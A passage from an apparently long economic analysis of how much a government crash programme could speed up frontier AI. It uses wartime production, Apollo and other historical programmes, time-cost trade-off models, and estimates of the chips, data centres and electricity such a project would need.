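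Ilzetzki found that the plants that built the most planes had often been more productive beforehand. The military may have sent its orders to the factories most likely to deliver. Earlier researchers had attributed these plants' higher productivity to the experience they gained from building more planes.

To get around this, he used changes in military strategy. Generals wanted more bombers after Pearl Harbor and more transport planes once the ground campaigns began, and neither change depended much on how well any one factory was running. He predicted demand for each production line from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. An extra 1% of demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. The result was similar after he accounted for floor space and longer shifts.

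The gains were largest in plants that were already stretched. Those that had used their floor space and machines most intensively early in the war had 60% larger gains in output per hour than the others, and about twice the gains in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". These plants sent more work to subcontractors and had less absenteeism. They may also have been quicker to replace near-handmade assembly with production lines, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. One weakness is that the early pressure was not assigned at random. The busiest plants tended to be older, though the result held when he controlled for age.

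Investment in new buildings took about nine months to produce usable floor space. Until then, a plant could increase output only by getting more from its existing buildings and equipment. The median plant ran its equipment at 52% of round-the-clock capacity by the end of 1942, compared with a normal rate of about 35%. Usage then fell as productivity improved.

Shipbuilding has a similar history. The first Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, took around 230 days to build, and by 1943 the typical one took about 40. Economists treated this as a classic case of learning from experience until Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, compiled new data from the National Archives on the yards' investment and the ships' quality. Adding the investment data changed the estimated rate of learning, and Ilzetzki reads the paper as showing that extra capital explains a large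 part of the productivity growth. Thompson also found that the yards gained some of their speed by building worse ships. A forecaster who attributes the whole improvement to experience would therefore overestimate what experience alone can do.

The yards also show how the limit on output can move, in this case from shipyard capacity to steel. The US Maritime Commission cancelled a large shipyard that the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins had been promised, and he blamed rival shipbuilders. Congressional committees investigated, and according to Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, the Commission showed that there was not enough steel, so another shipyard would not have increased output.

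### Did mobilisation make industry less efficient?

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the US wartime production miracle is largely a myth. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimated that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. The second figure implies that the same amount of labour and capital produced almost a fifth less in 1945 than in 1941.

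He calculated the change in productivity by subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output, giving labour a weight of 0.7 and capital, including government-owned factories, a weight of 0.3. He trusts the comparison between 1941 and 1948 most because he regards both as peacetime years. Only about one in twelve of the planes that America built between 1940 and the end of the war was complete by Pearl Harbor. Productivity fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941.

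Field's main explanation is that factories had to stop making what they knew how to make. *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025) cites a peacetime example that Field uses. Ford's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 while it retooled from the Model T to the Model A. War industry retooled on a national scale, and shortages made the disruption worse. Firms hoarded materials, and production lines stopped and started.

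The wartime figures depend on a judgement about quality that nobody can make with confidence. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) gives the example of the B-29 bomber, which cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, but if it was worth less, some of the extra cost was inflation and the industry produced less than it seemed to. The government was the only buyer, so there is no market price to show what a B-29 was worth. Field used consumer prices to adjust for inflation, which is hard to defend for bombs and tanks, and munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing in 1944. He argues that the alternatives may be worse, but the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

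Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. Ilzetzki compared planes of the same model from the same production line, where practice helps, while Field looked at all of manufacturing, including the months when factories were switching products. An AI project that bought more of the same chips for laboratories already using them would be closer to Ilzetzki's case. Merging laboratories that use different chips and software would probably cause some of the disruption Field describes.

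The dispute matters less for speed than it seems to. Even if Field is right, output rose enormously because the government paid for so much extra labour and equipment. Rockoff accepts Field's productivity estimates and still thinks the country could repeat the conversion, since it took hard work and a lot of money rather than a miracle.

### Apollo and the later programmes

Apollo grew more slowly than the wartime programmes, although President Kennedy had set it a deadline. NASA's yearly spending rose from about $0.7 billion in fiscal year 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 1.5x per year on average, and roughly doubled in the fastest years. Spending then fell, but engineers still had to finish, test and fly the equipment it had paid for, and the Moon landing came three years after the peak.

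NASA's leaders planned for trouble more realistically than Bush had. According to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, the first estimate in 1961 was $10 billion. James Webb, who ran NASA, objected that it assumed everything would work every time. His staff raised it to $13 billion, and he told Congress to expect more than $20 billion. *A new accounting for Apollo*, which draws on NASA's budgets, puts the final cost at $25.8 billion, or $28.0 billion with the robotic probes and the Gemini flights. The size of the workforce is less certain. WhatItCosts, a consumer website, says over 400,000 people were involved directly or indirectly, which is a looser count than the number on a payroll.

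France's nuclear programme had the lowest growth factor but sustained it the longest. In March 1974, after the oil shock, the government decided to build standard reactors in large batches. The first took about six years to build, so France started many before finishing any. Operation Warp Speed produced its first result the fastest. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the programme's launch, though the underlying research was already years old and one of the two makers, Pfizer, had accepted a government purchase order but no development money. Measuring from the government's decision makes a programme look faster when others have done the early work.

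### What the fast programmes shared

Most of these programmes aimed at something already known to be possible. France bought a proven type of reactor, and a Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel. Bomb scientists had strong theory but no proof. Ord thinks the fact that a bomb could work was among the most valuable secrets of the war, and the Soviet Union expanded its own project immediately after Hiroshima. But known feasibility does not guarantee speed. When Dreier (2026) wrote *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, the current American programme to return to the Moon, Artemis, had been running for more than eight years, about as long as Apollo took, and had not landed anyone. Dreier projects that Artemis will have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, against $290 billion for Apollo in 2025 dollars.

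An existing industrial base also seems close to necessary for fast growth, but it is not sufficient. America had aircraft firms and shipyards before it needed thousands of planes and ships, whereas Iraq may have lacked the industry that its bomb project needed. The GPS control system on the GAO's list had American contractors and ample money, but it was still long delayed.

Most of the fast programmes had one goal that anyone could check. Federal energy research in the 1970s had substantial funding but no such goal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* describes it as generally seen as less successful than the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* puts yearly spending in 2008 dollars at slightly under $3.4 billion for energy, $4.4 billion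 for the Manhattan Project and $7 billion for Apollo. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* say that the bomb and the Moon landing had a single government customer, while new energy technology had to win over many firms and households. The comparison is imperfect because spending on energy research never passed 0.1% of GDP, while the other two each reached 0.4%.

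Wellerstein also cites the War on Cancer, which seems like a failure because cancer still kills so many people, even though doctors can now treat many forms of it. An AGI project has no agreed endpoint, so it could also seem like a failure despite making progress.

The effect of tolerating waste is harder to judge. The military paid most aircraft makers their costs plus a fixed fee, and Field found that efficiency was a low wartime priority. Iraq's rulers were also willing to waste money, but their engineers were afraid to bring them bad news. The Manhattan Project could tolerate disappointing results from one method of separating uranium because it was already building another. Being willing to let some of the work fail may matter more than being willing to overspend.

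All seven programmes also began during a war, a contest with a rival power or some other emergency, so it is hard to credit their speed to management.

### How AI's own growth compares

The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown at similar rates without a state programme. Berg and Ho take 4x per year as the established trend, though their figures for two models give a slightly higher rate. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶. That is 19 times as much in 23 months, or about 4.6x per year, close to the fivefold growth of Manhattan Project spending. Growth in computing power is not quite comparable to growth in spending, because computing also gets cheaper. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, which leaves about 3x of their 4x to come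 from larger, longer or better-run training.

Private construction has been quick too. According to Berg and Ho, xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive.

Their hypothetical national project would have to scale up even faster. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 would be 500 times the size of Grok 3's, which requires growth of about 9x per year from that model's release. Pooling the country's chips would provide a one-time factor of four or five. The rest would require growth of just over 5x per year, roughly the Manhattan Project's rate but from a far larger starting point.

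No state could keep AI spending growing at the Manhattan Project's rate for even two years, because AI spending starts from a much larger base. The four big technology companies' planned capital spending is already about 2.4% of GDP. At the Manhattan Project's rate, fivefold a year, it would reach 12% after one year and 60% after two. Aircraft procurement peaked at about 10% of pre-war GDP, and all American government purchasing was 44% of GDP in 1945.

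Wartime aircraft production is therefore the more useful comparison, since it also began with working factories and became a large part of the economy. It grew about 1.9x per year by number of planes. TrendForce's forecast for the large cloud companies implies that their yearly spending will grow about 1.6x from 2026 to 2027 without any mobilisation. If a government raised that rate to 1.9x and held it there for two years, yearly spending would be about 40% higher than it would have been otherwise.

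## How much time money can buy

Extra money speeds up some steps of a project a lot, others slightly and some not at all, so the time it saves depends on which steps were holding the project up. A mobilisation that raised yearly AI spending by 40% would not bring advanced AI 40% sooner.

### The critical path

The critical path is a project's longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. It sets the finishing date, so saving a month on other steps doesn't make the project finish sooner. Engineers at DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s, at about the same time as the US Navy developed a similar method, PERT, for the Polaris missile.

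Suppose a company is building a new machine. The hardware takes 14 months and the software takes 11, and the two teams work at the same time. A joint test then takes two months, so the project lasts 16. The company can speed up the hardware with overtime, at $2 million for each month saved. Saving three months costs $6 million and shortens the project to 13 months. The hardware and software then both take 11 months, so the company has to shorten both to save any more time. If saving a month on the software costs $3 million, saving a fourth month on the project costs $5 million. That is more than double the price of each earlier month, although neither team has become less efficient.

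Project managers call this "crashing" a schedule. They pay to shorten the critical path until another chain of tasks is just as long, and then have to pay to shorten both. The spending does not shorten the two-month test. In practice, the price of saving time rises faster than in the example, because managers make the cheapest cuts on each chain first.

### A formula for the time saved

A simple model splits a project into serial time and compressible time, the part that money can shorten:

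duration = serial time + compressible time × (spending multiple)^(−e)

The spending multiple is the project's total cost divided by what it would have cost at the normal pace. The exponent e measures how much extra spending shortens the compressible part of the schedule. At e = 0, extra spending saves no time, and at e = 1, doubling the spending halves the compressible part.

Take a project that normally lasts seven years, two of them serial and five compressible, with e = 0.5. Quadrupling the spending halves the compressible part, because 4^(−0.5) is one half. The project then takes 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 years. The table shows how the answer changes with the spending multiple and e:

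| Spending multiple | Years if e = 0.25 | Years if e = 0.5 | Years if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

With e = 0.5, doubling the spending cuts the schedule by about a fifth, and halving the schedule takes about 11 times the spending. No amount of spending brings the project below two years, because the serial part takes that long regardless. The e = 1 case is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program when some of its steps have to run in order.

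A 40% rise in spending would shorten this project by nine months, from seven years to about 6.2. Even that assumes the extra money buys 40% more of what the project needs. If suppliers cannot expand and prices double, quadrupling spending only doubles the inputs, and the project takes 5.5 years instead of 4.5.

Economists usually state the trade-off as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises for each 1% cut in time. In the example, a 1% cut raises the cost by about 2.8% at the normal pace, but by 3.6% once spending has quadrupled, because serial time then makes up a larger share of the remaining time. An elasticity measured on ordinary projects therefore tends to understate the cost of a crash programme.

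### What the evidence shows

Much of the thinking about time and cost in research comes from studies of weapons. *The weapons acquisition process* (1962), by the economists Peck and Scherer, drew on detailed histories of 12 weapon programmes and seven commercial products. Scherer explained their reasoning in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Speeding up a very slow project saves money because overheads run for less time. Beyond a certain point, going faster costs more, for three reasons. Each extra engineer adds less than the one before. Teams start a step before the previous one has produced all its results, so some of their work is wasted. Managers also pay for several approaches at once in case one fails.

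General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Peck and Scherer that there was no trade-off between time and cost because the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer thought Schriever was describing the part of the time-cost curve where overheads dominate. The curve illustrated a principle rather than measured data. According to Williamson's review of research on defence buying, nobody tested Scherer's later version, which also included the weapon's quality.

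The trade-off between time and money is hard to measure because nobody runs the same research project twice at different speeds. Comparing different projects can make speed appear to add no cost, because technical trouble causes both delay and extra cost. Williamson cites a correlation of 0.57 between how late weapon programmes ran and how far they went over budget, but a manager cannot use it to estimate the cost of speeding up a particular programme.

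The same problem affects a much larger dataset. Lichtenberg's *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (1988) used Pentagon records on research that defence contractors had started on their own initiative. Basic research projects that lasted 1% longer used about 1.27% more staff time in total. For development projects the figure was below 1%. These elasticities of cost with respect to time show that bigger projects take longer, but they don't measure how much more it costs to finish a given project sooner. Most of the projects were also tiny, and the typical one employed about one professional for 17 months.

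One way round the problem is to ask managers what the same project would have cost at another pace. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) used managers' estimates to study 29 product innovations. It examined what raised or lowered the elasticity, and compared each project's most profitable schedule with its actual one. This method compares a project with itself, as the formula requires, but managers were guessing about schedules they had never tried.

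Building factories abroad also costs more when firms hurry. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated how much more for 20 plants built overseas with American technology. Speed was most expensive when the technology was new to the market, the project was large or the firm was large, although 20 projects are a small sample for separating those effects. A state AI project would probably have all three features.

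The strongest evidence against a simple trade-off between time and money comes from oil and gas. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, examined 459 investment projects from 1997 to 2010 and found that going faster would have made about 88% of them cheaper. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Going faster would have raised the cost of the other 12%. This resembles Schriever's claim and suggests that many companies run projects more slowly than the cheapest pace. Once a firm has removed its slack, though, going faster costs extra, so a crash programme could still be expensive. AI companies that are racing each other probably have less slack than oil companies, but a state project that went through ordinary procurement might have plenty.

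Haste can also reduce how much people learn. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that accumulated experience faster had lower success rates. The effect was worse in clinics that mainly treated complex cases. The aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied became more productive under pressure, but their workers were repeating the same tasks on the same models. Research is probably more like the complex fertility cases.

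None of these studies gives a value of e for AI research, so the 0.5 in the example is an assumption. A forecaster should report the answer for several values of e.

### Running several routes at once

Money saves the most time when nobody knows which approach will work. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filament. With enough laboratories, he could have tested them all in the same month. Early favourites are also unreliable. Scherer notes that the ranking of the Manhattan Project's rival methods of making bomb material changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

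If each route has a chance p of working and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of n works is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gave the example of ten routes, each with a 20% chance of working. All ten fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one works about 89% of the time. If each route takes a year, running them together gives an answer in one year and means paying for ten trials. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success takes about 4.5 years on average and means paying for about 4.5 trials. The faster plan costs about 2.2 times as much and takes less than a quarter of the time, so e is greater than 1 on a step like this.

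Speed costs more when the sponsor wants to be nearly certain of success. Scherer compared running every trial at once with spreading the trials over 25 periods. Running them together cost twice as much on average for an 80% chance of success, and 4.3 times as much for a 99% chance.

Parallel work can even save money. In a 1961 article, Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, imagined an air force choosing a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of turning out to be a good design, which then needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops a good design if it finds one. Scherer's 2011 paper reports Nelson's results for one and two prototypes, and the remaining rows follow from the same assumptions:

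| Prototypes at once | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 months |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9m | 42.3 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the air force from developing a poor design. Beyond two, extra prototypes save time but raise the total cost. If avoiding a month of delay is worth $1 million, three prototypes are best. The fifth prototype saves about a month and a half for $7.4 million. No number of prototypes can bring the total time below 40 months, since even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development.

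Scherer objected that Nelson had left out trying prototypes one after another. Building at most three in turn, and stopping at the first good design, would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any row in the table, but take 65.7 months. A patient buyer would choose this, but a government that expected huge benefits from every month saved would pay for parallel prototypes.

Running trials in parallel batches, one after another, can work well. Scherer modelled a search in which each trial had only a 1% chance of success and chose the number of trials that maximised expected profit. The most profitable one-year plan had 108 trials and a 66% chance of success. The most profitable two-year plan had up to 174 trials, with the second batch run only if the first failed. This raised the chance of success to 83%, while the expected time rose only from 1 year to 1.42. His model assumed that researchers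 learned nothing from failed trials. If they do learn, waiting for early results is worth more.

The calculation goes badly wrong if the routes can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of several routes to a new AI capability has a 30% chance of working, but all of them rely on one idea that is only 50% likely to be right. If the idea is right, each route works 60% of the time, which still makes 30% overall. Extra routes then help much less than the standard formula predicts:

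| Routes | Chance that at least one works, if independent | Chance if all rely on the same idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

If every route depends on the same idea, and that idea has a 50% chance of being right, adding routes cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. Scherer warned that this can happen when a single organisation runs many trials but favours certain broad approaches. That risk is a drawback of consolidation, because rival AI companies already run parallel programmes, and a merged project might leave one research director's preferences to shape them all. The loss could be small, though, since the companies already copy one another and build similar kinds of model.

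Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) made an earlier version of this argument. It recommended parallel routes when the technical advance is large, the best option is uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI research meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only for ideas that researchers can test on small models. If ideas need full-sized training runs, the routes have to share the same chips, and running four at once may leave each with a quarter of the computing power.

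### Brooks's law and software schedules

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, proposed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers need training from the people who are already behind, and managers have to divide up the work again. Coordination also gets harder, because doubling a team from 10 people to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

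Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, or 20 person-months, and their manager hires ten more. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the old team's time, so the team completes only five person-months of work. In the second month all 20 work, but coordination reduces their output by 30%, to 14 person-months. One person-month remains, so the project finishes slightly late. If ten months of work had been left, the same hires would have cut the schedule to just under eight. The effect of hiring therefore depends heavily on when it happens. Brooks was writing about projects near their deadline and admitted that he was oversimplifying. His evidence was mainly his own experience.

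Lawrence Putnam quantified the trade-off between effort and time in 1978, using records of software projects at the US Army's Computer Systems Command. In his model, the size of a program is proportional to effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3). For a program of fixed size, effort therefore rises with the fourth power of speed, so halving the schedule takes 16 times the effort. This corresponds to e = 0.25 with no serial time.

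Barry Boehm's COCOMO model, published in 1981, is based on 63 completed projects. A project's normal length grows roughly with the cube root of the work, so eight times the work takes about twice as long. Boehm estimated that finishing in three-quarters of the normal time adds 23% to the work, and he treated anything shorter as impossible. In a 2000 version based on 161 projects, the increase is 43%.

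The models give very different estimates of how much extra effort a shorter schedule requires. Cutting the schedule by a quarter takes 3.2 times the effort in Putnam's formula, against 1.23 times in Boehm's original model. But Putnam's formula allows added effort to shorten the schedule far beyond the limit in Boehm's model. Both men compared different projects with one another, so, as with Lichtenberg's data, it is difficult to separate the effect of haste from the difficulty of the work.

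Neither set of numbers should be used directly in a forecast for AI research. The models assume that programmers know what they need to build and that labour is the main cost. But AI researchers often do not know which idea will work, and they spend much of their time waiting for experiments that need scarce chips. The models also predate AI systems that can write much of the code.

Brooks's reasoning applies here better than the numbers do. A state that merged several laboratories would have to train people on unfamiliar software and settle who does what while the existing researchers were trying to work. Keeping the core team to a few hundred people, as Aschenbrenner suggests, would limit this disruption. Adding chips avoids most of it because researchers don't have to train new colleagues, though engineers still have to connect the chips and keep them running.

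### Delays that money cannot fix, and delays that redesign can

A project can be delayed for reasons other than a lack of money. In 1977, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, looked at weapon schedules. It found that full-scale development had not become significantly longer in 15 to 20 years, even though weapons had become more complex. But the time before full-scale development began had grown from less than two years in the 1950s to nearly five. Hiring more engineers for the development phase would not have recovered those three years.

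How much time money can save depends on what is delaying each step on the critical path. If a data centre is held up by a permit, a government could waive the permit without spending anything. If it is held up by a shortage of chips or the lack of a power connection, money helps only as fast as suppliers can deliver. If researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, neither money nor legal authority helps much.

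Some steps are done one after another only out of caution, and a programme can save time by combining them if it accepts more risk. Engineers had planned to add the three stages of the Saturn V, Apollo's Moon rocket, one by one over a series of test flights. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, ordered them to fly the whole rocket on the first test instead. If it had exploded, they would have lost all three stages and might not have known which one had failed. The test worked in November 1967, and the third Saturn V carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968.

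An AI project could make a similar choice by testing a new method at several model sizes at once instead of working up from the smallest. A forecaster can allow for this by giving serial time a range. In the seven-year example, if redesign might cut serial time from two years to one, quadrupled spending gives a schedule of 3.5 to 4.5 years. To save that extra year with money alone, the project would have to spend about 11 times the normal amount instead of four.

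## Compute: chips, data centres and electricity

A government could commit $244 billion a year to AI in a single budget, but the chips, data centres and power plants would take six months to five years to make or build. Berg and Ho published the calculation behind their estimate of a national project, so anyone can redo it and check how much it accounts for those delays.

### Rebuilding the national project estimate

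They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP and estimated the largest training run that chips bought with that money could complete in 100 days.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware budget | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases, if a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year | $195 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | $779 billion at first-year prices |
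| Computing speed | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| A 100-day run | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 40% utilisation | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, also uses 40%.

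An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the price in the third row is about $45,000 per chip, and the whole purchase is about 17 million H100-equivalents. The arithmetic is right, but two of the assumptions look generous. One is that 80% of the money goes on hardware. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner put the chips at about half the cost of a cluster, or a little over 60% with Nvidia's networking equipment. If hardware gets 60%, the run shrinks to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

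The other is timing. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold. About half of the third year's purchases would therefore enter use too late, which lowers the total by about a fifth.

Berg and Ho's second route starts from Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware then in the United States at about $99 billion, projected future purchases of about $230 billion a year, and arrived at 27 million H100-equivalents. They wrote that these could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the same utilisation and 8-bit numbers as before, the answer is lower:

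27 million × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take a run of about 160 days or a utilisation of 64%, and they mention neither. The error barely affects their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is close to the corrected one. Even the midpoint of the two routes, about 1.5 × 10²⁹, is only two or three months of normal growth behind the headline figure.

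The $230 billion a year projected in the second route is nearly the same as Apollo's $244 billion, as Berg and Ho noted. Their project would therefore mostly buy chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Its advantage comes from putting almost all of those chips under one organisation and using them for one training run.

The project's estimated two-year lead depends on the trend it is compared with. If the largest run grows 4x a year from Grok 3, it reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around August 2029, so the project would be about 20 months ahead. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings gives a trend of 5x a year, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. At 5x, companies reach that size at the end of 2028 and the project's lead shrinks to a year. We can't tell from recent data which rate is right, because the largest run in that summary is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

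### How much power 27 million chips need

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents at one site would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They concluded that power would not limit the project before chips did, but this conclusion is the weakest part of their estimate.

According to Berg and Ho's notes, a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and cooling and other overheads add 10%. At that rate, 27 million chips need 38 GW. Berg and Ho also assumed that new chips do 40% more work per watt each year. To get from 38 GW to 7.4 GW through efficiency alone, the average chip would have to be about five times as efficient as an H100. That would take nearly five years of such gains, which is too long for chips bought between 2025 and 2027. But the notes also list the 40% utilisation. If Berg and Ho multiplied by that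 too, the average chip would only have to be about twice as efficient as an H100, which is plausible because it takes about two years of gains.

So they appear to have assumed that a chip running at 40% of its top speed draws 40% of its maximum power. But chips still draw a lot of power while waiting for data. Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, and a site needs enough capacity for peak demand. Without the 40% factor, the project needs about 18.5 GW.

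Even this looks low compared with real data centres. The largest by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computing hardware Epoch AI puts at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds 20% to 40% for cooling and other overheads when it has no better evidence.

| Basis | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power for 27 million |
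|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Dean's forecast for all AI chips at the end of 2027 | 620 | 16.7 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without the 40% factor | 685 | 18.5 GW |
| Colossus 2, computing hardware only | 851 | 23 GW |
| Colossus 2, with 20–40% for overheads | 1,020–1,190 | 28–32 GW |

Chips that ship in 2027 should be more efficient than those in Colossus 2, so the last two rows are probably too high for a project that buys mostly new chips. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 GW, which scales to 18 GW for 27 million. This appears to support the 18 GW estimate, but the 10 GW may cover only the chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts all AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025 and attributes about 40% of the power such sites use to GPUs, the chips that do most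 AI computing.

Berg and Ho's plans for supplying a single site no longer work at 18.5 GW. They pointed to 8.8 GW of newly planned gas plants due in 2027, which would cover less than half. Their alternative was to expand the data centre at Abilene, Texas, or the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, by taking power from nearby plants. They estimated that this would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. By the same calculation, 18.5 GW would use about 10% or 29%, which residents would certainly notice. No company is planning a site close to this size. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW of computing hardware in 2028.

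The budget would cover the power plants. Berg and Ho priced theirs at about $8 billion, and at that rate 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, less than a tenth of one year's budget. They assumed a single site because it was the worst case. The chips that companies already run have electricity, so a project that trained across many existing sites would need much less new power. A project that put everything in one place, perhaps to guard it more easily, would run into the power limit first.

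### How long new capacity takes

Larger orders take longer to fill. The lead times below are estimates from an Epoch AI post that predicted slower growth in computing power. The sums are what a laboratory has invested in computing by the time it needs each step, not the cost of the step itself. The last column assumes that a state commits the money in January 2027.

| Step | Investment in computing | Lead time | Ready |
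|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | At once |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | January 2029 to January 2030 |
| Upgrade a chip plant substantially | $30 billion | 2 years | January 2029 |
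| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years | January 2031 to January 2032 |

At these speeds, a project that started in 2027 could not open a new data centre that year. But builders can sometimes work much faster, as xAI did when it built Colossus in four months.

Epoch AI concluded from the table that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Later in the same post, it puts the added time at eight months and suggests it might be only four. A year fits the table better, because lead times rise from zero at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion. That is four tenfold steps, which at eight months each would add less than three years.

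Based on this rule, Epoch AI expected a marked slowdown. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate someone would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time itself grows by less than two years. The rest of the delay builds up because investors wait for one round of construction to pay off before they fund the next. A state could avoid much of that wait by ordering the next data centre or chip plant before the last one had earned anything, though it would still have to wait for construction.

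The slowdown had not clearly begun by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that its commitments of about $50 billion for 2026 are roughly triple its 2025 budget. The computing power that chipmakers add worldwide each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowdown since then.

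The largest individual sites give the forecast more support. According to Epoch AI's construction data, the size of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 took the record in mid-2026 with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the next clear record on the schedule was a Google site with 2 million in October 2027. At the earlier rate, the largest site would have had more than 4 million by then. However, the schedule leaves out projects that have not broken ground, and Colossus 2 should expand in 2027.

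Some builders have also beaten the lead times in the table. In its post, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to be complete in late 2029 or 2030, but its newer ranking lists completion in 2028. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Private companies have already achieved some of the time savings that a forecaster might credit to a crash programme.

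### Packaging, memory and wafers

An AI chip needs three scarce things: logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Factories print the logic, which does the arithmetic, on silicon wafers. HBM supplies data fast enough to keep the logic working. Advanced packaging joins the two, mostly with a process called CoWoS at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

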